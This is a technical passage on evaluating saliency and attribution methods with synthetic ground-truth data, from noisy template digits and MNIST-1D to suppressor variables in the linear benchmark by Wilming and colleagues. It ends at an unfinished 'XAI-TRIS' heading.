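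Gradient times input nevertheless returns zero for all fifteen pixels, because the only two with any weight are dark. Integrated gradients from a black baseline also returns all zeros. The black image has the same log-odds as the input, −4.39, so there is no difference in output to distribute. Occlusion with black fails in the same way, because the two pixels that carry weight are already dark.

Shapley values computed against the average image again match the evidence exactly. Each gap pixel gets −2.20, which means evidence of ln 9 in favour of 3. On a two-pixel answer key, this map gets an AUC of 1, while the empty map gets ½, no better than a random map.

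Now suppose the designer had coded dark as −1 and lit as +1 in step 4. The pictures look the same on a screen and the best classifier makes the same predictions. Its formula becomes

f(x) = 2.20 · (x₁ + x₂)

with half the weight per pixel and no constant term. Gradient times input now gives each dark gap pixel 2.20 × (−1) = −2.20, which is correct. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline gives the same, because zero has become mid-grey. From a black baseline, now coded as −1, it still returns nothing. A benchmark that ranks gradient times input last under one coding may therefore rank it first under the other. Anyone who reports such a ranking should say how the pixels were coded.

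An answer key, like a heatmap, can miss dark pixels that matter. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues first test their framework on binary silhouettes of artificial birds, and they measure the importance of a part by setting its pixels to 0. This changes nothing in a region that is already dark, so a key built this way would assign zero to the gap pixels of a 3. Occlusion and integrated gradients from black would then pass, because they also assign zero to those pixels. In *AttributionLab* (2023), one task is to count the white pixels in an image modulo 30, and the key gives every white pixel an importance of 1 and every black pixel 0. That may suit a classifier designed to add up white pixels. But if a digit differs from its rival only by missing ink, the same rule gives 1 to the ink the two digits share and 0 to the pixels that distinguish them.

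In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review earlier experiments in which different baselines led to very different maps. In one, a zero baseline gave poor and unreliable results, and a mean image worked better. They argue that a baseline should be neutral for the classifier, so it must lie on the decision boundary, where neither class is preferred. It should also lie within the data and be the closest such point to the image. Their search algorithm moves an input back and forth towards samples of the two classes until the network's output is 0.5. They test it on artificial data with known informative features.

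On the template digits, the decision boundary is the set of images with x₁ + x₂ = 1. The closest boundary point to a clean 3 is the same image with both gap pixels at ½. With that point as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the correct −2.20 for each gap pixel. The rule does less well if noise has lit one gap pixel and left the other dark. This image already lies on the boundary, so it is its own baseline and every attribution is zero, which hides the strong, conflicting evidence from the two pixels (+2.20 and −2.20).

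Requiring the baseline to lie within the data also causes a problem when the images are strictly binary, because mid-grey pixels never occur and the only boundary images in the data have exactly one lit gap pixel. With one of these as the baseline, a clean 3 gets all of the −4.39 on one gap pixel and zero on the other. For this design, averaging over many real pixel values, as SHAP does, seems safer than using any single neutral image.

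### The evidence of one pixel under both noises

Now add the intensity noise. Under either class, a gap pixel is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 1 for a lit bit and one centred on 0 for a dark bit. Only the proportions differ:

p(x | 8) ∝ (1 − ε) · exp(−(x − 1)² / 2σ²) + ε · exp(−x² / 2σ²)

p(x | 3) ∝ ε · exp(−(x − 1)² / 2σ²) + (1 − ε) · exp(−x² / 2σ²)

Dividing both lines by exp(−x² / 2σ²) leaves a single quantity that depends on the brightness, the likelihood ratio of a lit bit to a dark bit:

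r = exp((x − ½) / σ²)

The log-odds evidence of the pixel is then

e(x) = ln [ ((1 − ε) · r + ε) / (ε · r + 1 − ε) ]

Without flips, ε is zero and this reduces to ln r = (x − ½)/σ², a straight line. A fully lit pixel at σ = 0.2 would contribute 12.5, or odds of about 270,000 to 1. With flips, the evidence levels off at ±ln((1 − ε)/ε). There is still a 10% chance that a flip lit even the brightest pixel, so no pixel can contribute more than ln 9 = 2.20.

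The slope of the curve is what a plain gradient measures:

e′(x) = (1/σ²) · (1 − 2ε) · r / [ ((1 − ε) · r + ε) · (ε · r + 1 − ε) ]

With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the curve is symmetric about ½, so brightnesses of 0 and 1 have the same slope and equal but opposite evidence.

| Brightness x | Evidence without flips | Evidence with flips | Slope with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.65 | 10.4 |
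| 0.7 | 5.0 | 2.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 2.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 2.20 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 12.5 | 2.20 | 0.0008 |

The gradient is largest at a brightness of ½, where the pixel carries no evidence, and about 24,000 times smaller at 1, where the evidence is almost at its maximum. Only about 2% of gap pixels fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so for nearly all images, a saliency map of the ideal classifier is close to zero on the pixels that determine the class. In a trained network, small leftover weights on the shared pixels could easily exceed 0.0008, and the map would then highlight the shared pixels instead. The score would be poor even if the network were almost perfect and the gradient were computed without error.

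Gradient times input also gets worse. With flips alone, it gave a lit gap pixel a value of 4.39. With both flips and intensity noise, it gives a pixel of brightness 1 a value of only 0.0008, but gives an uninformative pixel of brightness ½ a value of 10.

Methods that compare two inputs avoid this problem. The log-odds for the whole image are still a sum over the gap pixels, e(x₁) + e(x₂). For such a sum, integrated gradients returns e(xᵢ) minus the evidence at the baseline. With a mid-grey baseline, this is exactly e(xᵢ). SHAP with independent pixels also returns e(xᵢ), because the evidence averages to zero over the two classes. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives about 4.39 for a lit gap pixel and nearly zero for a dark one, as before.

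A small network can represent this curve. With L = ln((1 − ε)/ε) and u = (x − ½)/σ², the evidence equals

e(x) = s(u + L) − s(u − L) − L

where s(z) = ln(1 + exp(z)) is the softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. Four hidden units, two for each gap pixel, therefore compute the Bayes-optimal log-odds exactly. If we replace the softplus by the ReLU, the curve becomes a straight ramp between brightnesses of 0.41 and 0.59 with a flat line on either side. The gradient on the flat parts is then exactly zero, as in the example by Sundararajan and colleagues in which an input got no credit once the function had stopped rising.

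Test accuracy cannot show whether a network has learned the flat parts. With two gap pixels, the best decision is to answer 8 whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and a linear network can make that decision every time. Its gradients would be the same for every image and would pick out the right pixels. A second network with the same accuracy but better probabilities would have gradients near zero. A saliency map could thus pass on the worse network and fail on the better one. Step 8 therefore compares the network's log-odds with the exact ones.

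### A gain shared by the whole image

So far the shared pixels have been useless to the classifier, but a shared gain g makes them useful. If g is known, the evidence from a gap pixel with value x is e(x/g), so the same pixel value can give different evidence depending on the image's overall brightness.

Suppose the gain g is either ½ or 1, with equal probability, and both gap pixels in an image have a brightness of 0.4. If the eleven pixels that are lit in both templates have a brightness near 1, the gain must be 1, and a gap pixel at 0.4 is more likely to be a dark pixel with some noise than a lit one. Each gap pixel then contributes −1.65, and the probability of a 3 is 96%. If those eleven pixels are instead near ½ and the gap pixels are unchanged, the gain must be ½. The gap pixels then correspond to 0.8 on the original scale, each contributes +2.19, and the probability of an 8 is 99%.

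Changing only pixels that have the same value in both templates reversed the classification. On their own, these pixels carry no information about the class, since their distribution is the same for 3s and 8s. They are useful only for interpreting the gap pixels, which makes them suppressor variables in the broad sense. A faithful map has to give them some relevance, but scoring it against a two-pixel mask would treat that relevance as a mistake.

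The same difficulty can affect other answer keys. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, filled and empty, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, to expose blurred maps. The background does not predict the class, so any attribution to it counts as an error. That is safe only if the background doesn't help the classifier interpret the shape. If overall brightness varied from image to image, a good classifier might well use the background.

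A designer who wants a clean two-pixel key should therefore fix g at 1. Turning the gain on can show how methods treat shared context, but it requires a key based on the classifier's output. The designer can at least use the gain stored in step 7 to check whether the network's log-odds follow e(x/g) when the gain changes.

### Choosing ε and σ

The two noise settings determine the best possible accuracy. Without a gain, and for the two-pixel rule above,

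accuracy = 1 − ε − (1 − 2ε) · Φ(−1/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At ε = 0.1 this gives the following values, alongside the evidence and slope that a fully lit gap pixel would have.

| σ | Best accuracy | Evidence at x = 1 | Slope at x = ½ | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 80 | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 90.0% | 2.20 | 20 | 0.0008 |
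| 0.5 | 83.7% | 1.42 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 70.8% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In the examples in *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector*, binarized MNIST digits are mostly clear at σ = 0.1, blurred at 0.5, and barely identifiable to a person at 1.0. On a 3 × 5 grid the eye has far fewer pixels to average over, so values of σ near 1.0 are probably too noisy to be useful.

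The choice of σ also affects which methods look good. At σ = 0.5, the slope at a fully lit pixel is still two-thirds of its maximum, and a plain gradient would easily find the gap pixels. At σ = 0.2, it would usually miss them. Testing at only one noise level could therefore make saliency maps look either good or bad, so it seems better to report results for several values of σ, including one where the gradient finds the gap pixels and one where it usually misses them.

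The main reason to set ε above zero is that attribution methods alter images. They delete pixels, invert them or fill them with values from other images, and without flips the altered images may be unlike anything in the training set. This problem is severe in handwritten MNIST. With flips, each of the 32,768 binary patterns on the grid has a positive probability. For example, a clean 3 with one particular gap pixel switched on makes up 2.3% of all images at ε = 0.1, but would never occur without flips.

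The protection is weaker for large changes. At ε = 0.1, almost 99% of images have at most four flipped pixels. An all-black image, the usual baseline, needs at least eleven flips and has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. No training set will contain one, so a network's output for it depends on extrapolation. Mid-grey pixels are also rare at small σ. SHAP partly avoids both problems because it replaces absent pixels with values that pixels actually take, but it can still combine those values into unusual patterns.

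Flips also match pixel-flipping, a standard heatmap test that alters the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how fast the classifier's output falls. According to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), Bach and colleagues did this on MNIST by inverting the almost binary pixels. On the template digits, inversion is the same operation as the noise in step 3. Inversion also works for dark pixels. Inverting one gap pixel of a clean 3 raises the log-odds by 4.39, while setting it to zero does nothing.

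A larger grid needs a higher flip rate. Suppose we enlarge each template pixel to a 4 × 4 block and still flip every small pixel independently. The two gaps now contain 32 discriminative pixels, and at ε = 0.1 the best classifier would make fewer than one mistake in 100 million images. A network could ignore most of the 32 pixels and still appear perfect, and we could not tell from its accuracy which ones it used. Raising ε to 0.4 lowers the best accuracy to about 87%, and each pixel then shifts the log-odds by only 0.41. Alternatively, we can flip each block as a whole. This keeps the best accuracy at 90%, but it makes the pixels in a block copies of one another, so there is no longer a unique way to divide the credit among them.

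### MISO and the artificial cells

The closest published mixture of flips and intensity noise uses much larger images. *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations* (Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick, 2022) introduces MISO, a generator for images like the tissue slides that pathologists examine. MISO starts from 24 pictures found on the web, enlarges them to at least 2,000 pixels on each side, and reduces them to binary silhouettes. Each pixel then has a 10% chance of switching to the opposite extreme value, which is the flip step with ε = 0.1. MISO puts its intensity noise in a different place from the digit generator, filling the background with random greys between 0 and 1 and leaving most silhouettes black or white.

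The generator produces six two-class tasks. Machiraju and colleagues cut the images into patches of 96 × 96 pixels and gave each patch the label of its image. They then trained VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, and a variant with attention modules, which learn how much weight to give different parts of the patch. The table lists each network's AUC, which measures how well it separated the two classes of patches (½ is chance). It also lists an F-measure for each network's best heatmap, which combines precision and recall to measure how well the heatmap matched the designed object (1 is a perfect match).

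| What separates the classes | VGG-19: patches | VGG-19: map | With attention: patches | With attention: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White or black object | 1.000 | 0.475 | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| Light grey or dark grey object | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.585 |
| Shape of the object | 0.500 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.627 |
| White or black dots | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.691 |
| Black discs inside a white object | 0.500 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.350 |
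| One large object or many small copies | 0.500 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.664 |

In the supplement by Machiraju and colleagues, *Datasets to Evaluate Megapixel Image Classifiers & Explanations*, VGG-19 performed at chance on five of the six tasks, including the one that requires only telling light grey from dark grey. They conclude that the attention network is easier to interpret, and suggest that VGG-19 predicts well from features that people cannot recognise. The classification results suggest a simpler explanation, that VGG-19 had not learned most of the tasks, in which case an empty map may describe it correctly. The template digits would have the same problem without the check in step 8.

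MISO's answer keys mark where a person would expect the explanation to be. Machiraju and colleagues say that they measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human interpretation, and leave faithfulness aside because it is harder to evaluate. They also scored only the images of one class, which in the first task is the class with white objects, so it is unknown whether the methods would have found the black objects. The task with black discs inside a white object is the closest to the dark gap pixels of the 3, and the attention network's map scored lowest there. Darkness may not be the cause, because most patches from an image with discs contain no disc but still carry the image's label, which alone would make the task harder.

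Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, drew coloured cells instead of silhouettes. Nine of their ten classes are round or rectangular cells that differ in an inner bar or cross, the colour of the border, or the number of tails. The tenth class has no cell. Simple formulas draw each shape with noisy outlines on one of three backgrounds. The same code produces a ground-truth heatmap, in which background pixels get 0, the body of the cell gets 0.4, and the features meant to distinguish its class get 0.9. Marking both the body and these features partly solves the problem of choosing between all lit pixels and the discriminative ones.

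They fine-tuned three pretrained networks, which reached accuracies between 95% and 99%, and tested eight attribution methods. To score an attribution map, they scaled it to between −1 and 1 and sorted its pixels into five bands, two of them for negative values. A pixel counted as a hit only if it fell into the same band as in the ground truth. They repeated this for a series of thresholds, because a single threshold might misclassify values close to it. No method's precision rose much above 0.4, and recall was mostly low. Many maps traced the edges of the cells and left the interiors blank.

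The digits show how much of this could be due to the scoring. On a clean 8, a key of this type would give the two gap pixels 0.9 and the eleven other lit pixels 0.4. The exact evidence for 8 over 3 is 2.20 on each gap pixel and zero elsewhere. A map of this evidence marks only the two gap pixels, so its precision against the key is 1. But the eleven shared pixels count as misses, so its recall is only 2/13, or 0.15. Similarly, a map that leaves a cell's interior blank may be correct, because the interior may not have helped to separate one kind of cell from another.

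Missing parts are a problem here too. A plain round cell differs from a cell with a bar only in lacking the bar, yet its key marks the border as the distinguishing feature and gives the place where the bar would be only 0.4, the same as the rest of the body. The key also has no negative values, although several methods produced them. For two methods, Tjoa and Guan noted that negative values covered some of the right regions, so taking absolute values would improve recall, but they found the signs hard to interpret. They also acknowledged that there may be no unique, unambiguous way to define the right heatmap, and recommended that users agree in advance on what counts as an explanation.

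Their own method, mabCAM, uses that agreement as a training target. The network has a second output trained directly on the answer-key heatmaps, and its heatmaps scored above 0.8 on both precision and recall. It classified digits correctly 90% of the time, less often than the three other networks. The high heatmap scores show that a network can learn to reproduce the answer key, but they are little evidence of how it chose the class, since the training would have rewarded the same heatmap whatever the classification relied on.

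## One-dimensional digits whose templates move: MNIST-1D and SVEA

On the seven-segment display and the 3 × 5 grid, every pixel of a digit's template stays in the same place, so one mask works for all images of a class. In MNIST-1D, each sample is a sequence of 40 numbers containing a digit's template at a position that varies between samples. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) introduced the dataset as a low-compute substitute for MNIST in research on how networks learn, and Greydanus and Kobak (2024) published a peer-reviewed version, *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*. The default set has 4,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples.

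### From twelve points to forty

The ten templates are hand-made curves of twelve points each. Their values are horizontal coordinates instead of brightnesses, and when plotted they trace a line that resembles the digit. The generator turns a template into a sample in six steps:

1. Padding adds 36 to 60 points, which makes the sequence 48 to 72 points long.
2. Translation moves the template along the sequence by a random distance, with a maximum setting of 48.
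3. Scaling multiplies the template's values by a random factor. The published list of default settings gives no range for it.
4. Noise comes in two kinds, a smooth one with a scale of 0.25 and an independent one with a scale of 0.02.
5. Shear adds a straight sloping line to the whole sequence, with a scale of 0.75, as a counterpart to slanted handwriting.
6. Downsampling reduces the sequence to 40 points.

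The smooth noise comes from a Gaussian filter with a width of two points. Before downsampling, the correlation is 0.94 between adjacent noise values and 0.37 between values four points apart. Greydanus wanted noise that is easy to confuse with the templates, and random bumps about as wide as a digit's strokes serve that purpose.

The last step also changes the template's width. A template that fills 12 of 48 points before this step fills 10 of 40 after it, and one that fills 12 of 72 fills fewer than 7 of 40. Padding therefore makes up 75% to 83% of each sample.

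### What movement changes

A smaller example shows what happens to the answer keys. Take five positions in a ring and two templates, one with two lit points side by side and one with a dark point between them:

```
 A:  1 1 0 0 0
 B:  1 0 1 0 0
```

If each template is now rotated by a random number of positions, every position is lit in two of the five rotations of A and two of the five rotations of B, so the log-odds evidence of any single point is zero. The classes are still perfectly distinguishable by whether the lit points are neighbours. A linear classifier cannot use this difference, because any linear score has the same average over the five rotations of A as over those of B. No threshold can therefore put every A on one side and every B on the other.

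One function that does separate A from B counts the adjacent lit pairs and subtracts the number of lit pairs that are two apart. It gives +1 for A and −1 for B. With an all-dark baseline, integrated gradients assigns ½ to each lit point of an A. Occlusion assigns 1 to each, because removing either point destroys the pair. On the linear classifiers of the earlier designs, the two methods would agree if they used the same reference value.

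The accuracies Greydanus measured follow the same pattern. In the shuffled version, one fixed permutation rearranges the points of every sample. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a network that reads the sequence one point at a time.

| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
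| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| GRU | over 99% | 91% | 57% |
| Experienced person | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

A linear classifier does well on handwritten MNIST digits, which sit near the centre of the image. On MNIST-1D it gets only a third of the samples right. That is still better than the one in ten expected by chance, probably because the shifts do not cover all positions equally and some digits have a higher average value than others. Shuffling the positions separates neighbours but keeps the information at each position. It lowers the accuracy of the two networks that rely on neighbours by more than 30 percentage points and does not lower that of the other two classifiers.

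We can write down the best classifier for a simplified version with only random shifts and independent Gaussian noise of width σ. Let tᵢ(k, s) be the value at point i when the template of digit k sits at position s. If all digits and positions are equally likely, then

P(k | x) ∝ Σₛ exp( Σᵢ xᵢ · tᵢ(k, s) / σ² − c(k) )

where c(k) = Σᵢ tᵢ(k, s)² / 2σ², which does not depend on s as long as the template fits inside the sequence. The inner sum slides the template along the sample and measures the fit at each position, which is what a convolutional filter computes. The outer sum is dominated by the positions where the fit is best.

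The gradient of the log-odds for digit k over digit j is

∂f/∂xᵢ = [ t̄ᵢ(k) − t̄ᵢ(j) ] / σ²

Here t̄ᵢ(k) is the average of tᵢ(k, s) over all positions, weighted by how probable each position is given the sample and the digit. So the ideal gradient moves with the digit, whereas a linear classifier has the same gradient for every input. The ideal gradient can also be non-zero in the padding, if the rival digit's template fits a bump of noise there better than it fits the real template.

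### Carrying the mask along

A mask for MNIST-1D has to undergo the same changes in position and length as the sample. It starts as twelve ones. Padding adds zeros, and translation shifts the mask by the same distance as the template. Scaling, noise and shear change the sample's values but not their positions, so the mask stays the same. Downsampling must interpolate the mask and the sample in the same way.

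Suppose a template has 20 points of padding before it and 28 after it, so it occupies points 21 to 32 of 60. After downsampling to 40 points, points 15 to 21 lie wholly inside the template, point 14 gets a mask value of 0.67, and point 22 gets 0.23. A cut-off at ½ gives a mask of eight points, from 14 to 21. One can also keep the fractions as weights.

The data file contains the clean templates but not their final positions. The generator is public and has a fixed default seed, so anyone can rerun it and store the positions.

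This mask corresponds to the key that marks every lit pixel on the grid. A discriminative mask for a pair of digits also requires choosing how to align their templates, because the rival digit's template may fit best a few points to the left or right.

The padding is also somewhat relevant, because the sloping line from the shear step runs through the whole sample. A classifier can estimate the slope from the padding and subtract the line from the template, much as it could estimate the gain from the pixels shared by the 3 and the 8. Setting the shear to zero would give a cleaner ground truth.

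### SVEA

*SVEA* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis, 2021) compares attribution methods on MNIST-1D. Its baseline network has three convolutional layers with 25 channels each and one dense layer, with 13,960 parameters in total. It reached 87.7% test accuracy after 200 passes through the training data. Each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on only nine neighbouring points, and the dense layer has separate weights for each of the 40 positions, so the network has to learn from the 4,000 samples that a digit's class doesn't depend on its position.

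Two of the eight methods in their results, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, are already familiar. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM are class activation map (CAM) methods, which add up the activation maps of a convolutional layer and differ in how they weight them. RISE covers random parts of the input many times and scores each point by the average output over the copies in which that point was visible. SISE replaces most of that randomness with a smaller set of masks taken from the network's activation maps.

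Sattarzadeh and colleagues reduce every map to one window of twelve points, the region of explanation. The window is centred on the map's highest score, or covers the first or last twelve points if the peak is close to an end. They then evaluate the windows with four metrics.

In the **understandability test**, the windows replace the original samples in both the training and the test set. Ten linear classifiers, one per digit, learn to recognise the digit from the twelve values, and the score of attribution method g is their test accuracy:

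R(g) = (1/N) · Σ over test samples of [ predicted digit = true digit ]

The square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula has ≠ in place of =, which would count errors, but the text calls the result accuracy.)

**Drop** and **increase** mask everything outside the window and run the baseline network again. With p(x) as its confidence in the digit it originally predicted and x̃ as the masked sample, the usual formulas are

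Drop = (100/N) · Σ max(0, p(x) − p(x̃)) / p(x)

Increase = (100/N) · Σ [ p(x̃) > p(x) ]

A low drop and a high increase are good. The fourth metric, **keep and retrain**, is the convolutional network's test accuracy after retraining on the windows alone.

| Method | Understandability (%) | Drop (%) | Increase (%) | Keep and retrain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 66.4 | 7.64 | 41.0 | 88.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.1 | 9.85 | 40.4 | 87.8 |
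| SISE | 61.5 | 12.19 | 38.5 | 86.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 59.0 | 17.81 | 33.9 | 82.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.6 | 26.18 | 36.4 | 70.9 |
| Score-CAM | 42.1 | 27.03 | 28.9 | 73.4 |
| XGrad-CAM | 39.3 | 24.69 | 37.7 | 72.0 |
| Plain gradient | 32.7 | 29.54 | 29.6 | 72.7 |

Every method improved on the 29.7% that linear classifiers reached when trained on the full samples. Training the classifiers took 17.9 seconds on average on an ordinary processor, excluding the time needed to compute the maps. RISE, which ranked first, is very slow to compute on large images.

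RISE and integrated gradients lead on all four metrics. The order between them is less certain, because with 1,000 test samples each accuracy in the first column has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The keep-and-retrain result for RISE is the most convincing in the table. A network given only twelve of the 40 points does as well as one given all of them, which would be hard to explain if the windows often missed the digit.

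From the plain gradient's windows, a convolutional network recognised 72.7% of the digits and a linear classifier only 32.7%, although both received the same twelve values. The windows must therefore have contained much of the template, but at varying positions. Sattarzadeh and colleagues attribute the method's weakness to gradient saturation, where the function is flat and its gradient vanishes, but alignment may matter as much. If a map peaks at the start of the template in one sample and at its end in another, both peaks are correct, but the windows contain different halves of the digit, and a linear classifier cannot align them. Sattarzadeh and colleagues prefer the linear test to keep-and-retrain because it separates the methods more clearly. Some of that separation probably reflects how consistently a method peaks at the same part of a digit rather than whether it is right about the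 network.

The window rule may add to the problem. Taken literally, the printed condition centres the window only for peaks at points 13 to 27 and uses one of the two end windows for peaks at the other 25 points. A template at points 10 to 17 with a peak at point 12 would have five of its eight points outside the window.

### What the known templates could have added

None of the four metrics uses the known position of the template. Drop and increase perturb the input, and the other two retrain a classifier. Sattarzadeh and colleagues present it as an advantage that their tests need no annotations and would work on any data. But they also write that an ideal method's windows should pick out the digit templates, and they could have checked that directly on MNIST-1D.

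*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) had already scored saliency methods on synthetic time series by precision, among other metrics. With the mask from the regenerated data, the simplest score is the share of samples in which the map's peak falls inside the template. A random map would score 17% to 25%, depending on the padding. The AUC of the whole map against the mask would use all 40 of the map's values instead of only the peak, and it would not penalise a method for peaking at different parts of the digit.

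The mask would also help interpret the 66.4%. Linear classifiers trained on windows centred on the true template would give a realistic upper limit, because templates vary in width, scale and slope even when the windows are placed perfectly. RISE would be close to that limit if it were 70%, but well short of it if it were 95%. Randomly placed windows would give the lower limit, and windows centred on each sample's largest value would show what accuracy a simple method can reach without using the network.

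A classifier retrained on the chosen points can be accurate even if they are the wrong points. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes a test of this on synthetic data with known ground truth. A predictor retrained on the features selected by one method, VIBI, reached 97% accuracy, although none of those features lay in the true region, possibly because a method can reveal the class through which points it chooses, whatever their values. SVEA's methods do not learn to select points for a second classifier, so the risk is smaller there, but only a comparison with the mask can rule it out.

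A mask still describes the data and not the network, which misclassified 12.3% of the test samples. For a misclassified sample, a faithful map may well highlight a bump in the padding. To check what the network used, a tester can use the generator to make two changes to a sample and record how much each one shifts the network's log-odds. The first change redraws the padding noise and keeps the template in place. The second keeps the padding and puts another digit's template in the same position. If the first shift is small and the second is large, the network relies on the template, and the mask is a fair ground truth for that sample. Unlike drop and increase, this procedure never blanks out part of a sample, which would give the network a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

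One could also compute the exact log-odds for the full generator. The 25 paddings and roughly 48 shifts give about 1,200 placements for each digit, and summing over these while integrating numerically over scale and slope is a modest calculation. The result would show how far 87.7% lies below the best possible accuracy, which nobody seems to have published for MNIST-1D.

The table covers eight methods tested on one small network in 2021. Sattarzadeh and colleagues expected some methods to behave differently at larger scale. In particular, on large images RISE tends to spread its scores over the whole image and integrated gradients tends to give very sparse maps, so these two winners may be among the methods whose results worsen most. No later attribution study on MNIST-1D appears to exist. Greydanus and Kobak list other uses for the data, such as comparing architectures and pruning networks,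 and *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) compares classifiers.

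## Correlated noise and the dispute over suppressor variables

In the pixel digits, flips and brightness noise affected each pixel independently. Unless the whole image shared a gain, a classifier could learn nothing about the noise in one pixel from another pixel. In scans and photographs, a shadow that darkens a stroke can also darken the paper beside it. A classifier can then estimate how dark the shadow is from the paper and correct the stroke for it. The paper is a suppressor variable, and researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should mark it.

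### Two pixels under the same shadow

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain the problem with two features, which we can treat as two pixels of a digit. Let s be +1 for an 8 and −1 for a 3. Let x₁ be a gap pixel and x₂ a pixel in the blank margin, with both brightnesses measured from their averages. Uneven lighting n affects both pixels equally:

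x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Suppose n follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A classifier that sees only the margin pixel is right 50% of the time, since n has nothing to do with the digit. One that sees only the gap pixel is right 69% of the time, because the lighting often outweighs the signal. With both pixels, the lighting cancels and the classifier is always right:

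f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = (s + n) − n = s

Now take an 8 in deep shadow, with n = −3. The gap pixel reads −2, which on its own suggests a 3. The margin pixel reads −3, and the difference is +1, the correct answer. The methods divide the credit very differently:

| Method | Gap pixel x₁ | Margin pixel x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | 3 |
| SHAP, absent pixels filled in independently | −2 | 3 |
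| SHAP, absent pixels filled in according to those present | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and occlusion also give −2 and 3 if their reference value is zero. The fourth row may be surprising because this version of SHAP accounts for the correlation between the pixels. The expected output stays at 0 when only the margin pixel is known, but falls to −0.46 when only the gap pixel is known. Adding the margin pixel second therefore raises the expected output by 1.46, and averaging over the two orders gives the margin pixel an attribution of 0.73.

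Only the last method gives the margin pixel nothing. The activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for brain imaging, is the covariance of each feature with the classifier's output:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f(x))

Here the output equals s, which varies with the gap pixel but is independent of the margin pixel. The pattern describes the whole data set, so it is the same for every image.

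The size of a suppressor's weight can also mislead. If the margin pixel recorded only a tenth of the lighting, the best classifier would need a weight of −10 on that pixel to cancel the lighting, and the gradient would make the margin look ten times as important as the gap.

Wilming and colleagues give a medical example to show why this matters. A physiological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good classifier uses the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

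### The linear benchmark of 2022

Wilming and colleagues turned the example into images of 8 × 8 pixels:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

- y is the class, +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- a is the signal pattern, with one blob in the upper left corner and another of opposite sign in the lower left.
- d is the distractor pattern, with blobs in the upper left and upper right corners.
- ρ is the strength of the distractor in one image, a draw from the standard normal distribution.
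- η is Gaussian noise on all 64 pixels, with random correlations between them.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the proportions of the three parts and add up to 1.

The upper left corner contains both signal and distractor, like the gap pixel above. The upper right corner contains the distractor but no signal, like the margin pixel. The answer key is the set of pixels where a is not zero, so any score in the right half of the image counts as a false positive.

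Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from λ₁ = 0 to 0.08, and divided the remaining weight equally between distractor and noise. They trained linear classifiers, which can be Bayes-optimal on these data. Validation accuracy was at chance for λ₁ = 0 and nearly perfect for λ₁ = 0.08.

They scored the absolute values of each map by AUC and by precision at the lowest threshold that excludes at least 90% of the pixels outside the key. The second score does not penalize missed pixels, because a classifier need not use every pixel that carries signal. The two scores gave similar rankings.

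At the highest signal strength, the activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score. FIRM measures how the expected output changes with one feature, and on these data it equals the activation pattern up to a rescaling. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the activation pattern to networks by estimating a pattern for every unit. SHAP and LRP reached moderate scores. LIME levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle one pixel's values across images and measure how much the predictions worsen. The shuffling methods and LRP gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contains only the signal.

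The SHAP result agrees with the two-pixel calculation. Wilming and colleagues used the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, and it still marked suppressors as important. They suggest that attribution methods fail because the methods treat correlated features as if they could vary separately, but this cannot be the whole explanation.

The activation pattern's success is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark favors it. On these images, the covariance between a pixel and the class is proportional to a, which the method estimates, and the ground truth is the set of pixels where a is not zero. One could get almost the same map from the images and labels without any classifier. Wilming and colleagues also noticed that the single-image maps of PatternNet and PatternAttribution closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain.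 This does not lower their scores here, because the ground truth is the same for every image, but it would on MNIST-1D, where the template moves.

### XAI-TRIS

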